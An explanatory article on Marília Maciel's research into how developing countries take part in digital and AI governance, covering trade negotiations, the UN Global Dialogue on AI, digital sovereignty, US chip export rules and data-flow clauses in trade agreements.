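# Marília Maciel on Global South participation and digital sovereignty in AI governance

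## Maciel's work and the unequal capacity of countries to negotiate digital rules

Marília Maciel is a Brazilian researcher who studies how governments make rules for the internet, digital trade and artificial intelligence (AI), and how those rules affect poorer countries. She is Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security at Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, mainly from developing countries. She argues that the Global South (developing countries, mainly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) negotiates digital rules from a weak position, even where it has a full right to attend. She also writes on digital sovereignty, a political community's claim to decide for itself how to govern digital technology, infrastructure and data. Her work addresses AI largely through trade, because AI systems need data, specialised hardware and computing services, and trade rules apply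 when any of these cross a border.

Maciel came to trade from internet governance. She was a researcher and coordinator at the Center for Technology and Society of the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. According to the biography *Marília Maciel*, on the website of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, she later sat on a UN working group on improving the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, from 2011 to 2012. She then joined the executive committee of NETmundial, a conference held in São Paulo in April 2014. A coalition of stakeholder groups convened the conference with the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (Maciel, Zingales and Fink, 2015, *The Global Multistakeholder Meeting on the Future of Internet Governance (NETmundial)*). Her doctorate at the University of Bordeaux Montaigne dealt with the securitisation of information technology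 in US-China relations. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat, which justifies exceptional measures and reduces democratic scrutiny.

### Where governments make digital and AI rules

The Internet Governance Forum grew out of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments, companies, civil-society groups and technical experts meet at the forum to discuss policy, but they do not write treaties. DENIC, the German domain registry, notes in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) that the General Assembly has since given the forum permanent status.

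Rules made at the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind its members. Its older agreements on goods, services and intellectual property already cover parts of the digital economy, and a group of members has negotiated further rules in the Joint Initiative on e-commerce. Before the WTO's March 2026 ministerial meeting, von der Weid, Görgen and Maciel raised three questions in *Digital economy at a crossroads*, including whether such smaller groups may legitimately negotiate at the WTO. They wrote that the answers determine developing countries' policy space, the range of laws and policies a government can still adopt under its international commitments.

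Most recent rules on digital trade come from preferential trade agreements, which are treaties between two or more countries outside the rules common to all WTO members. In *Contemporary Trends in Digital (Trade) Governance and Rulemaking*, a set of training slides for small states, Maciel (2025) traces the model for these rules to the United States. From 2002, US trade negotiators had a mandate to remove barriers to e-commerce, and technology and entertainment companies lobbied hard for it. The best-known agreement to follow this model is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose digital chapter many later agreements copy. The United States withdrew before the other eleven countries concluded the agreement.

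Such clauses can affect AI directly. In *Navigating the Digital Divide* (2024), Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel point out that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends a ban on source-code disclosure to the algorithms expressed in that code. Such a clause can limit what a regulator may ask an AI developer to disclose.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the newest of these forums. The General Assembly created it by consensus, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, its mandate is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and help close "the digital divides between and within countries".

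### An open door in 2011

Maciel's argument about participation long predates her work on trade. With Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza, a colleague at the Rio centre, she examined who took part in the Internet Governance Forum between 2006 and 2010. The forum had very low formal barriers because anyone could register online and every participant had equal time to speak. *Multi-stakeholder participation on internet governance* (Maciel and Pereira de Souza, 2011) calls this openness a necessary condition that "reveals nothing about the actual involvement of actors".

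Their figures show that European attendance stayed high and steady over the five years, while average attendance from Africa and Latin America was considerably lower. Attendance from a developing region rose when the region hosted the meeting, but the newcomers did not keep coming afterwards. In 2010, 81% of the people who followed the forum remotely were in developing countries. The authors take this as a sign that lack of money, more than lack of interest, kept people away. That inference is reasonable, but remote figures for a single year cannot show how many of those people would have travelled with funding.

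The forum's agenda took shape in Geneva, at planning consultations and meetings of its advisory group. Participants from outside Europe had to find money to travel there, so few civil-society groups from developing countries were present when others decided what the forum would discuss.

Formal rules also limited participation in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which was reviewing the forum. Companies and academic bodies could attend its meetings fairly easily, but civil-society organisations needed UN consultative status or accreditation from the 2003 and 2005 summits. This requirement kept out groups founded later, many of them in developing countries, though some got in by registering under another organisation's name.

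A year later, in a statement to the same commission, Maciel (2012) extended the point from attendance to the substance of policy. She said that many developing countries were still working to get people online while regional groupings, mostly in the North, were deciding how to treat privacy, e-commerce and intellectual property. Policies "formulated by only a fraction of the world population" were, she argued, narrowing the options that developing countries would have later. She asked for a new shared process instead of handing the problem to an existing UN body, because she thought those bodies were too closed to non-governmental participants.

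### From a seat to a signed agreement

*Data and Digital Trade Law* (Maciel, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives the fullest version of the argument. Maciel presents the obstacles as separate but interlinked. They can also be read in the order a negotiating team would meet them.

Negotiators from developing countries usually start from a draft written by someone else. Maciel writes of structural asymmetry, a lasting difference in markets, expertise and resources that weakens one side before negotiations begin. Advanced digital economies frame the issues and supply the default wording, and developing countries come under pressure to accept rules designed for another stage of development. There is some evidence of this in the Joint Initiative, where Morosini and colleagues found that developed countries had written most of the proposals on cross-border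 data flows and that Nigeria was one of the few developing countries to submit a text. Countries that stay out of the talks are still affected, since rules that the largest economies adopt tend to become the benchmark for everyone else. Some governments therefore join before they have much of a digital sector to defend.

To change the draft, a team needs specialists who can foresee which laws their own country may want years from now. They also have to know how much room other delegations have to negotiate, or they cannot build a coalition. Maciel notes that this knowledge is hard to assemble with few resources and under negotiating pressure. The number of forums makes it harder. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies*, Christopher Painter made the same observation about cybersecurity, saying that parallel regional and UN processes stretch smaller countries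 that want to take part meaningfully.

Maciel's passage on asymmetry relies on earlier studies, including the one she wrote with Morosini and Tasquetto, and doesn't count negotiators or compare delegations. The economist Karishma Banga provides separate support in *Digital Trade, AI Governance, and the Rise of New Powerbrokers*, where she lists capacity gaps, lobbying and geopolitics among the forces that limit how far Global South governments can regulate AI.

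How much a well-prepared negotiating team can obtain depends on the size of its country's or bloc's market. The European Union can use access to its market as leverage. The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, have small markets and, in Maciel's words, "little leverage to demand exceptions or special provisions". Some also lack reliable electricity and connectivity, so they cannot process data at home and have few realistic alternatives to exporting it raw.

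Singapore has a small domestic market, yet it convened the Joint Initiative with Australia and Japan. Wealth and expertise can evidently make up for size, which supports the point about specialists but weakens the one about markets.

The last difficulty comes after signature, when a government has taken on binding duties but lacks the institutions, technical systems or staff to carry them out. Trade agreements usually address this with "best endeavour" clauses or transition periods. Maciel considers both inadequate, because the clauses promise help in terms too vague to rely on and the transition periods postpone the burden without reducing it. She warns of a two-tier system in which the countries that most need the benefits of an agreement cannot obtain them. The burden falls on firms too. For example, Morosini and colleagues write that agreements increasingly refer to high data protection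 standards, and that without help with compliance, small companies in developing countries will find it harder to compete with large ones.

### Maciel's remedies

Maciel proposes that countries with weak bargaining power negotiate as a region. The African Continental Free Trade Area's Digital Trade Protocol promotes data flows within the continent and encourages its parties to pool resources for data centres and cloud systems. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations is preparing a comparable agreement. Maciel suggests that regions could also jointly fund training for officials to write alternatives to the standard templates, and share technical analyses and model clauses.

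Regional talks do not guarantee different rules, however. Latin American governments have largely reproduced the CPTPP model in agreements among themselves. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that wider coalitions also face a problem, because "developing countries" can include Nigeria and China, and richer WTO members would resist broad exceptions that covered both.

In *Shaping the Global Data Economy*, Maciel (2026) recommends backing think tanks in the Global South that can give strategic support to trade negotiators. Some small states could also draw on the Commonwealth for technical cooperation. Morosini and colleagues argue that developing countries need support from parties they trust, since assistance could otherwise be used to press them to accept an agreement. Maciel works for an organisation that trains diplomats, so she has a professional interest in this remedy, but that does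 not weaken the point about trust.

For the gap between commitments and implementation, she wants treaties to tie duties to assistance. Her model is the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. It lets a developing country adjust the timing and extent of its duties to its capacity. In the Joint Initiative, Côte d'Ivoire proposed to carry this approach over to digital trade, with additions from Indonesia and China. Each developing country would sort the provisions of the future agreement into three groups:

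- provisions it will apply as soon as the agreement enters into force;
- provisions it will apply after a transition period;
- provisions it will apply only once it has received assistance and built the necessary capacity.

The third group distinguishes the model from an ordinary grace period. Under Article 13 of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a developing country does not have to implement the provision until it has the capacity. Wealthier members that want the rule to take effect therefore have a reason to pay for the help.

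The proposal did not survive in this form. In March 2024 the three conveners of the Joint Initiative circulated a compromise text that, according to Morosini and colleagues, made assistance voluntary and no longer let countries make implementation conditional on it. Countries would also have to name the provisions on which they needed help when the agreement entered into force, whereas an earlier draft had given them a year. Because negotiating documents were restricted, they could hardly ask outside experts to help them prepare. Côte d'Ivoire had a seat, a written proposal and allies, but it still lost the most important clause. The episode is stronger evidence for Maciel's account than her general statements about asymmetry.

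Maciel's 2026 report uses a different example, the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which also lets poorer countries adjust their timetables and adds needs assessments, reporting and review. Her March 2026 slides name both agreements. Under either agreement, releasing a country from a duty does not provide the money to fulfil it, and Maciel observes that financial support for development is shrinking. If donors do not pay, the country keeps its policy space, but the rule stays unapplied and the country does not gain the capacity it was promised.

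### The UN Global Dialogue as a test

Maciel's recent remarks on AI have mainly concerned access to it. On a conference panel in August 2026, she described how export controls and other economic-security measures affect each layer of AI, from hardware to models to language and content, and make it harder for Global South countries to obtain advanced systems. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Data Trilemma* summarises the panel. The first UN Global Dialogue provides a separate check on her older claim about attendance. The civil-society groups that reported on the Dialogue gave their own views, not hers.

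More than half of the world's states attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance by all three published counts below. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), count more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

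Developing countries also had some influence over the agenda. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia's. According to EJIL: Talk!, human rights divided the delegations, and the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention them. The recurring theme was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. In the version of their summary on UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs also name gaps in computing power, skills and institutional capacity among the factors that determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. This is evidence against reading Maciel as saying that attendance achieves nothing.

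Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* gives a less favourable account of the preparations, which included online consultations with three minutes for each speaker. More than 600 participants registered for one of them, and hearing them all would have taken 30 hours. On 12 May 2026 many people who had registered to speak never appeared on the speakers' list, and the organisers had published no criteria for choosing among them. Data Privacy Brasil accepted that no UN process can hear everyone, but asked for public selection criteria and for priority to joint statements by coalitions.

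Diana Mosquera, who directs the Latin American organisation Diversa, had better access than most and spoke on a panel with heads of state and ministers. In *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes*, Mosquera (2026) still asked how Global South representation could become real influence. She called for documents well ahead of meetings, regional consultations in several languages between sessions, and funding for organisations with fewer resources. Maciel and Pereira de Souza had identified much the same barriers fifteen years earlier.

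These complaints concern civil-society groups and their speaking time. Maciel's 2026 argument is about governments, trade negotiators and binding texts, so the Geneva meeting is more direct evidence for her 2011 findings than for her later ones. The closest link to the later argument came from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, whose *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for multilateral commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss and share lessons, and it creates no duties that a government could refuse to carry out until it receives financing.

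## What Maciel means by digital sovereignty

A government that negotiates from weakness gives up some control over its own digital policy. Maciel examines what that control consists of in *Digital sovereignty*, an opinion piece she wrote in a personal capacity. It appeared in early April 2025, as new US tariffs led other governments to call for more autonomy.

### Autonomy without self-sufficiency

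Maciel takes her definition of sovereignty from the philosopher Raf Geenens, for whom speaking of sovereignty means adopting the point of view from which a political community can "consciously understand itself as an autonomous agent". She keeps as a benchmark the principles associated with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, from which discussions of sovereignty often start: territorial integrity, non-interference and legal equality among states.

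A company, even one more powerful than some states, is therefore not sovereign, because sovereignty is a claim that a political community makes and a company is not a political community. Other scholars use the word more loosely. In Digital Watch's *The Interplay Between Digital Sovereignty and Development* (2025), the transcript of a European workshop, the researcher Sofie Schönborn mentions debates about corporate sovereignty and the models of data sovereignty that Māori communities have built. Maciel's definition excludes companies but can include Māori communities, since a political community need not be a state.

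Her definition also separates autonomy from self-sufficiency. Autonomy is the capacity to choose how to respond to outside pressure instead of reacting automatically. Maciel compares a state to an organism, which has to limit outside disturbance but also needs some of it to adapt. An autonomous state decides how much foreign technology and influence to accept, and can revise that decision later. By this test, a country that buys its cloud services abroad may still be autonomous if it can set conditions or switch suppliers, while a country with its own data centres may not be if another government can dictate the rules for them.

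The test is hard to apply because it depends partly on perception. Maciel writes that unequal relations were not in themselves a problem as long as the weaker side had enough room for manoeuvre to see itself as autonomous. She does not say how much room is enough, and a government can misjudge its own position.

### What the state is for

Maciel describes the history of digital policy as a play in three acts. In all three, governments struggle because their legal authority is territorial, while the digital economy operates across borders.

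Under the liberal approach, governments responded by removing barriers. The state's job was to give cross-border companies a secure and predictable environment. Economic security meant a stable order where markets could work without interference from other concerns. The Clinton administration promoted this model abroad, though Brazil, India and some Western European countries resisted. Trade agreements then turned it into binding rules, which cut costs and reduced discrimination against foreign providers but also left governments less room to set their own policies. Russia and China continued to defend digital sovereignty, while elsewhere the term came to suggest backwardness, authoritarianism or protectionism.

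The US government was more active than this model implies. Maciel cites a commitment, reported in 1992, to spend on areas such as fibre optics and national computer networks at twice the rate of spending on the Pentagon's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Other countries relied more on foreign investment. Those that accepted the trade rules without comparable public spending were following only part of US policy.

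Maciel calls the next stage digital liberalism with a social project. Support for the liberal model weakened as a few countries and companies took most of the gains and individual rights suffered. Economic security now meant a state strong enough to restrain dominant companies, protect vulnerable people and redistribute wealth. Her main examples are the European Union's laws on personal data, digital markets and online services. These laws limited cross-border flows, though the EU did not present them as a challenge to liberalism. The EU also clashed with the United States over privacy exceptions in the WTO talks on e-commerce. The same inequalities produced a postcolonial idea of digital sovereignty, directed against powerful actors who appropriate other communities' data and digital resources.

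Neo-mercantilism also strengthens the state, but its purpose is state power and security, which it puts ahead of open markets and social goals. It equates economic security with national security. Maciel says the turn to neo-mercantilism began before the Trump administration, which accelerated it. She cites US Vice-President JD Vance, who told the 2025 AI Action Summit that US cooperation on AI depended on other countries adopting rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

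This history fits the United States and the EU better than other countries. Mueller (2020), in *Hague Keynote Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, points out that China sheltered its home market while inviting in foreign capital and technology. It therefore never went through the same kind of liberal stage. The stages also overlap. Maciel finds the EU's direction unclear, because proposals for a European "EuroStack" of technology still appeal to social values while EU officials increasingly talk of "strategic autonomy", a term borrowed from defence.

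### Centre and periphery instead of North and South

Maciel finds postcolonial criticism useful but does not think the digital divide runs neatly between North and South, so she prefers the terms centre and periphery. She describes the digital economy as a network in which a few central actors control the technology, infrastructure and knowledge that everyone else depends on. The dependence is mutual but very uneven, so a decision at the centre can disrupt the whole network.

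The terms explain why rich Europe also worries about becoming a digital colony. At the workshop, Constantinos Balictsis of the Greek telecommunications regulator, speaking in a personal capacity, said that countries outside Europe design and make 80% of the technologies and services Europe needs for its digital transformation. He said European platforms account for barely 5% of global market value.

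Europe's large market still gives it leverage that most developing countries lack, and governments elsewhere have imitated its privacy law. Maciel's terms help identify possible allies, but they can obscure how much those allies differ in bargaining power.

### How sovereignty can turn against citizens

Neo-mercantilist economic security and national security both aim to protect the state, so people easily confuse them. Maciel considers this dangerous because national security deals with threats to a country's survival, so the confusion opens economic policy to securitisation. She points to the growing number of US executive orders that declare emergencies over digital technology, including AI. Many rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which she associates with a wartime mentality.

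Appeals to digital sovereignty can give officials another reason to extend their control over networks and data. Maciel fears officials will put geopolitical aims ahead of individual rights, social goals and the environment where democracy is weakening, in rich or poor countries.

She gives no detailed example of a government using sovereignty against its own people, but *What's Digital Sovereignty?*, by Pacheco da Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, cites Russia's Internet Sovereignty Law, which lets the government filter internet traffic. India's promotion of "indigenous" web browsers is a more disputed case. The Internet Governance Project's *IGP Year in Review 2025* (2025) dismisses the browsers as a way for the government to spy on users through root certificates, the files that tell a browser which encrypted connections to trust.

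### The AI diffusion rule

Maciel's AI example is a US export regulation, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 as one of its last acts. It covered advanced chips and model weights, the numerical parameters that encode what an AI system has learned. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain how it divided the world:

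- close US allies faced almost no restrictions;
- countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off;
- all other countries could buy chips up to a limit.

Each country in the large middle group was limited to the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with the US government. The biggest cloud companies could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries. The group included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel as well as India, which supports Maciel's view that dividing countries into North and South is a poor way to tell who depends on whom.

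Maciel used the AI Diffusion Rule to show that governments now put their own priorities ahead of those of companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle had opposed the rule without success, and she wrote that Trump had so far upheld it. About six weeks later, on 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to rescind the rule, two days before it was to take effect, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the formal repeal came only in late 2026.

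A later rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because US officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. It also restricts data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to significant computing power. For the five countries, exporters don't need a licence to sell to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, but they must report the sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

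The repeal weakens Maciel's example, because the companies got the outcome they wanted. The 2026 rule fits her account better. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and it took effect on the day it was published. But state and corporate interests can also coincide, as they do in the exemption, which lets a qualifying US cloud company equip a data centre in Brazil without a licence while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one.

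### Her four recommendations

Maciel doesn't ask governments to give up the word "sovereignty". She thinks people can easily rally around it, and she doubts that those who want urgent action will examine it closely. Her recommendations are meant to reduce the risks.

Maciel begins with democratic control. She argues that governments should avoid legal instruments that bypass debate, and should set up bodies to make sure that sovereignty policies benefit more than the state and a few domestic "champions". A national company that copies an unequal business model does not make citizens more autonomous. These bodies are the most important safeguard in her argument, but she does not specify who would sit on them or what powers they would have.

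She also wants to separate economic security from national security. In her view, only a few transactions convincingly concern both, and the list of transactions treated as sensitive will keep growing unless it is limited. Countries could instead treat economic security as a condition they share and maintain through cooperation. Advanced AI chips are a hard case because they have both commercial and military uses, and Maciel offers no criterion for deciding it.

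On inequality, Maciel advises developing countries to seek allies among richer countries that are also trying to become more autonomous. She also advises them to prepare for security concerns to determine who gets technology and knowledge, even if they do not share those concerns. The chip controls of November 2026 support this warning.

Her last recommendation is to distinguish attacks on classic state sovereignty from dependence on foreign technology. An attack might be an information operation to destabilise another country's politics, or an attempt to impose one country's laws on another. Maciel places a US lawsuit against the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes in this category. A country can reduce its dependence over years by building infrastructure or finding more suppliers. The distinction matters most to poorer countries. A state without its own data centres has the same right to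 non-interference as any other, and Maciel argues that other states have a duty to uphold that right now, before any "sovereign infrastructure" exists.

### A test for Europe

Maciel presented these ideas at EuroDIG, the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, on 13 May 2025. She named three problems: neo-mercantilism, the erosion of democracy, and the concentration of wealth in the digital economy. She said Europeans should decide "which goals our project of digital sovereignty should promote" instead of looking for a common definition of the term. A project that did not make individuals more autonomous or help to sustain the planet would not meet her criteria.

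She also called for partnerships with developing countries. She said these countries no longer want to supply only raw materials and labour-intensive work, and want to "move up the value chain" into better-paid stages of production. Europe has an opportunity to help them do this as some donors withdraw from development cooperation. She advised against choosing partners because they are "like-minded", a term she finds polarising, and preferred cooperation on concrete projects.

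Vittorio Bertola, of the software company Open-Xchange, objected online. He did not see how products from the Global South could end Europe's dependence on the United States and China, when the aim was some degree of European autonomy. Schönborn replied that Europeans first have to say which technologies they want autonomy in, and why.

Maciel answered that Bertola had missed her point. She supported greater European autonomy and did not want to replace Europe's present suppliers with ones from the Global South, but she objected to treating supply chains as weapons. She was "kind of shocked" that *The Economist* had suggested ways for Europe to retaliate against US tariffs through the digital economy, since these would hurt Europe too. She said decades of trade had lowered the price of the equipment Europe needs for its data centres. She also argued that partnerships make a country harder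 to coerce, and credited China's ties with the Global South for its ability to withstand US tariffs.

She applied the same reasoning to AI. She thought a French suggestion to stop data flowing to US AI systems was unwise, because the systems would then represent French culture poorly. She proposed instead that European public bodies give priority to European suppliers, and she criticised the European Parliament for choosing a US provider to curate a database of cultural materials.

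Her reply clears up the misunderstanding but does not fully answer Bertola. Diplomatic and trading partners can soften outside pressure, but they do not supply the cloud services or AI models that Europe lacks. A participant from Croatia's science and education ministry similarly said that Europe had to produce something before it could be sovereign. The procurement proposal also conflicts with Maciel's other aims, because a preference for European suppliers would disadvantage companies from developing countries as well as US ones, unless Europe extended it to its partners.

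The workshop's official messages, published in EuroDIG's *The Interplay Between Digital Sovereignty and Development* (2025), endorse global cooperation in general terms. Their text on partnerships refers to opportunities for "all European stakeholders" and does not mention developing countries.

### The case for the open internet

In the essay's title, Maciel asks whether digital sovereignty means the end of the open internet. She left most of her answer to a planned second part on what autonomy and sovereignty could mean at each layer of the internet. The Internet Governance Project's *Digital Sovereignty and the Open Internet* (2025) announced a debate on the question for 4 April 2025, with Maciel and the project's director, Milton Mueller, among the five panellists.

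Mueller makes the strongest case against sovereignty claims. In his 2020 keynote he defined sovereignty as supreme and exclusive authority over a territory. The internet does not fit this model, because anyone can use its protocols and non-state bodies administer its names and addresses. He regards it as a global commons, like the high seas. A state that wants sovereignty over it must either cut itself off or impose its authority on everyone else. No major economy can realistically cut itself off, and only one state could rule the whole network. Mueller concludes that a country cannot have both sovereignty over the internet and a globally connected network.

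He expects the attempt to do great damage even though it cannot succeed. In the Internet Governance Project's *The Debate on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), he writes that it would divide communities of science, culture and commerce along national borders. He also credits the globalisation of markets with nearly all economic progress since the Second World War, but gives no figures there to support such a large claim. Even if the claim is correct, it does not answer Maciel's complaint that countries shared the gains unevenly.

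Mueller also denies that state sovereignty protects individuals. At a 2021 Internet Governance Forum session (IGF, *Beyond hype*, 2021), he gave the example of a European government telling people which cloud provider to use, which increases the state's control by taking a choice away from individuals. Andrew Campling replied that Europeans lose the protection of their privacy law when they store data with US companies, because US law gives US authorities access to the data. He could accept different parts of the internet following different rules if protecting citizens required it.

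Others question whether the open internet was ever free of state power. Tech Policy Press' *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon* describes US control over cloud services, app stores and semiconductors as digital sovereignty under another name. This supports Maciel's account of centre and periphery, but it does not show that more national control in other countries would make users better off.

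Maciel's definition avoids part of Mueller's dilemma. Mueller's argument concerns exclusive authority, which a state either has or lacks, whereas autonomy comes in degrees. A government can regulate foreign companies or favour local suppliers for its own offices without disconnecting from the network or governing all of it. Maciel also shares Mueller's fear of securitisation. He warned in 2020 that treating information technology as a security matter would start "an anarchic war of all states against all others".

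Mueller and Maciel disagree about whether the word "sovereignty" is safe to use. Mueller argues that it means state authority, whatever its advocates intend, and that Europeans who popularised it will share the blame if governments close off the internet. Maciel admits that security officials may appropriate the word. Her safeguards would have to be much more specific to show that her meaning can prevail over the officials'.

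According to Mueller, most multinational US companies complied with European privacy law because they did not want to lose European business, and only a few blocked European users instead. A country with a small market that sets equally demanding rules has less reason to expect companies to stay.

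## How data rules in trade agreements affect development

Maciel also considers the risk that companies will leave a small market in her work on data. In *Data and Digital Trade Law*, she examines what developing countries gain or lose when trade agreements limit their power to regulate data that crosses their borders. She argues that neither free data flows nor forcing companies to store data locally brings development by itself. A country benefits when its own people and firms can turn data into something useful.

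### How data gains value

Data gains value in stages, as a company collects, stores, processes and analyses it, then builds the results into a product or service. A record of a single taxi ride, for example, is worth almost nothing, but a company with millions of records can predict demand and set prices. AI belongs to the later stages and also needs processing power and algorithms, so a country that supplies only data will not get an AI industry in return.

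Several companies can use the same data at once without using it up, and combining two datasets can reveal more than either does separately. These properties favour sharing, but Maciel gives several reasons why the benefits go to a few countries and firms. Companies need infrastructure and skills to use data, and in 2021 the United States and China had more than half of the world's largest data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 65% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Companies also keep competitors away from their data through contracts, intellectual property and technical barriers. A company with more data can improve its service, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

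The data divide is the resulting difference in countries' ability to collect, process and profit from data. Maciel cites UN figures that show poorer countries falling behind. Services that companies can deliver digitally rose from 49% of world services exports in 2015 to 56%, but stayed at about 16% in the least developed countries. Over the same period, the combined share of Africa and Latin America in exports of information and communications services fell from 3.3% to 2.5%. Unreliable electricity and a lack of investment could also explain much of the gap, so the figures don't show that trade rules caused it.

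### Why governments restrict data flows

Governments introduced more than 1,900 data-related policy measures between 2020 and 2023. Maciel gives six reasons for restricting flows across borders:

- privacy, so that personal data keeps equivalent protection abroad;
- enforcement, so that tax inspectors, auditors and police can get the records they need;
- cybersecurity, so that data does not go to places with poor protection;
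- national security, so that foreign governments cannot obtain military or other sensitive information;
- economic security, so that rivals cannot steal industrial secrets or exploit a country's dependence on them;
- industrial policy, so that data from the country helps local firms to grow.

Maciel warns that governments can use enforcement as an excuse for censorship and can define national security broadly enough to cover ordinary commercial data.

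The measures also differ in strictness. Data localisation requires companies to store or process data inside a country's territory. The mildest rules require a local copy but let companies send other copies abroad, while the strictest also forbid transfers. A government can restrict transfers without requiring local storage, but if the conditions are costly or unclear, companies may keep the data in the country anyway.

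### What the treaty clauses require

Trade agreements limit these measures through two kinds of clause. A data-flow clause requires governments to let companies send data abroad as part of their business. The CPTPP's clause reads, "Each Party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means". A localisation clause bars governments from requiring companies to use or build local computing facilities as a condition of doing business.

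Mexico and Panama agreed on the first binding data-flow clause in 2014. By September 2025, according to Maciel, 74 of the 477 agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on data flows and 44 had rules on localisation. Her totals do not separate binding provisions from voluntary ones. Few of the provisions applied to the poorest countries until the African Continental Free Trade Area adopted its Digital Trade Protocol in 2024. More than 30 least developed countries could ratify the protocol. Its data-flow clause covers only transfers for digital trade.

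Because the clauses are broad, their effect depends heavily on the exceptions. Many agreements copy the WTO's general exceptions. To rely on one, a government has to show that its measure serves a listed aim, is necessary for it, and is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Many data clauses also have their own exception for a "legitimate public policy objective", with similar conditions. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, has a broader security exception that lets each government decide what its own security requires. This gives governments more freedom but makes the rules less predictable for their partners.

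*The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) compares three models: the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), the e-commerce agreement of the South American bloc Mercosur, and the agreement between the EU and New Zealand. The South Centre published the paper but says the views in it are the authors' alone.

| | USMCA (2019) | Mercosur (2021) | EU–New Zealand (2022) |
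|---|---|---|---|
| Bans all limits on data flows | Yes | No | No |
| Covers data sent to countries outside the agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bans localisation requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes governments prove that public-interest measures are necessary and proportionate | Yes | No | Not for privacy |

All three ban localisation, so the main difference is how far a government may regulate transfers.

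### A constructed example of local storage

In a hypothetical example, a small country and a large one each require a foreign cloud company to store its customers' data locally. A suitable data centre would cost the company $40 million a year in either country. Before that cost, the company earns $10 million a year in the small country and $600 million in the large one.

In the small country the company would lose $30 million a year if it complied, so it leaves. Local banks and shops have to find another provider, which may be worse or more expensive. In the large country the company builds the data centre and still earns $560 million. Maciel likewise writes that the decision depends on a market's size and strategic importance.

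The large country gains some construction work and a customer for its energy suppliers, and it may import fewer computing services. But data centres employ relatively few highly skilled workers, and the company still owns the software, algorithms and datasets that earn most of the money, so the profits can go abroad. Local storage does not guarantee legal control either, because laws such as the US CLOUD Act let a company's home government obtain data that the company stores abroad.

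If both countries later join an agreement that bans localisation, they have to repeal their laws unless an exception applies. Such a ban may harm small countries less than large ones, because the large country gives up real bargaining power while the small one gives up a measure that had already failed. Maciel does not discuss this consequence. A data-flow clause is a greater concern for small countries than a localisation ban because it can also limit their privacy laws.

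Maciel gives Ireland as a real-world example. EU privacy law does not require local storage, but its strict conditions on transferring data abroad led many technology companies to build data centres inside the EU. They chose Ireland partly for its tax incentives. Ireland's own market is small, but a company there can serve the whole EU, so the case also supports Maciel's advice to negotiate as a region.

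### Technology transfer and economic security

Maciel describes a dilemma between openness and the freedom to regulate. Broad data localisation rules can discourage investment, raise costs and cut a country off from global services. A country that does not regulate data at all may fail to protect its citizens and lose the trust of foreign firms. Each government has to find its own balance and defend it in trade negotiations, for which it may have few specialists.

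Governments used to promote development by attaching conditions, known as performance requirements, to foreign investment so that local people could learn new technology. For example, a government could admit a car maker only if it trained local engineers. International economic agreements now rule out many of these conditions. Maciel argues that data-flow clauses add to the problem, because a company that can send all its data to headquarters for analysis has less reason to do advanced computing or research in the country where it collected the data. Local workers then have fewer chances to learn from the company's experts.

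The argument is plausible, but Maciel does not give an example of a company that kept research at home because of a data-flow clause. It also conflicts somewhat with her view that local storage often creates little value. If storing data locally brings few benefits, a country may not lose much by letting the data leave. She answers that both the benefit and the loss depend on other policies, and she advises governments to invest first in people and firms that can understand foreign technology and build on it.

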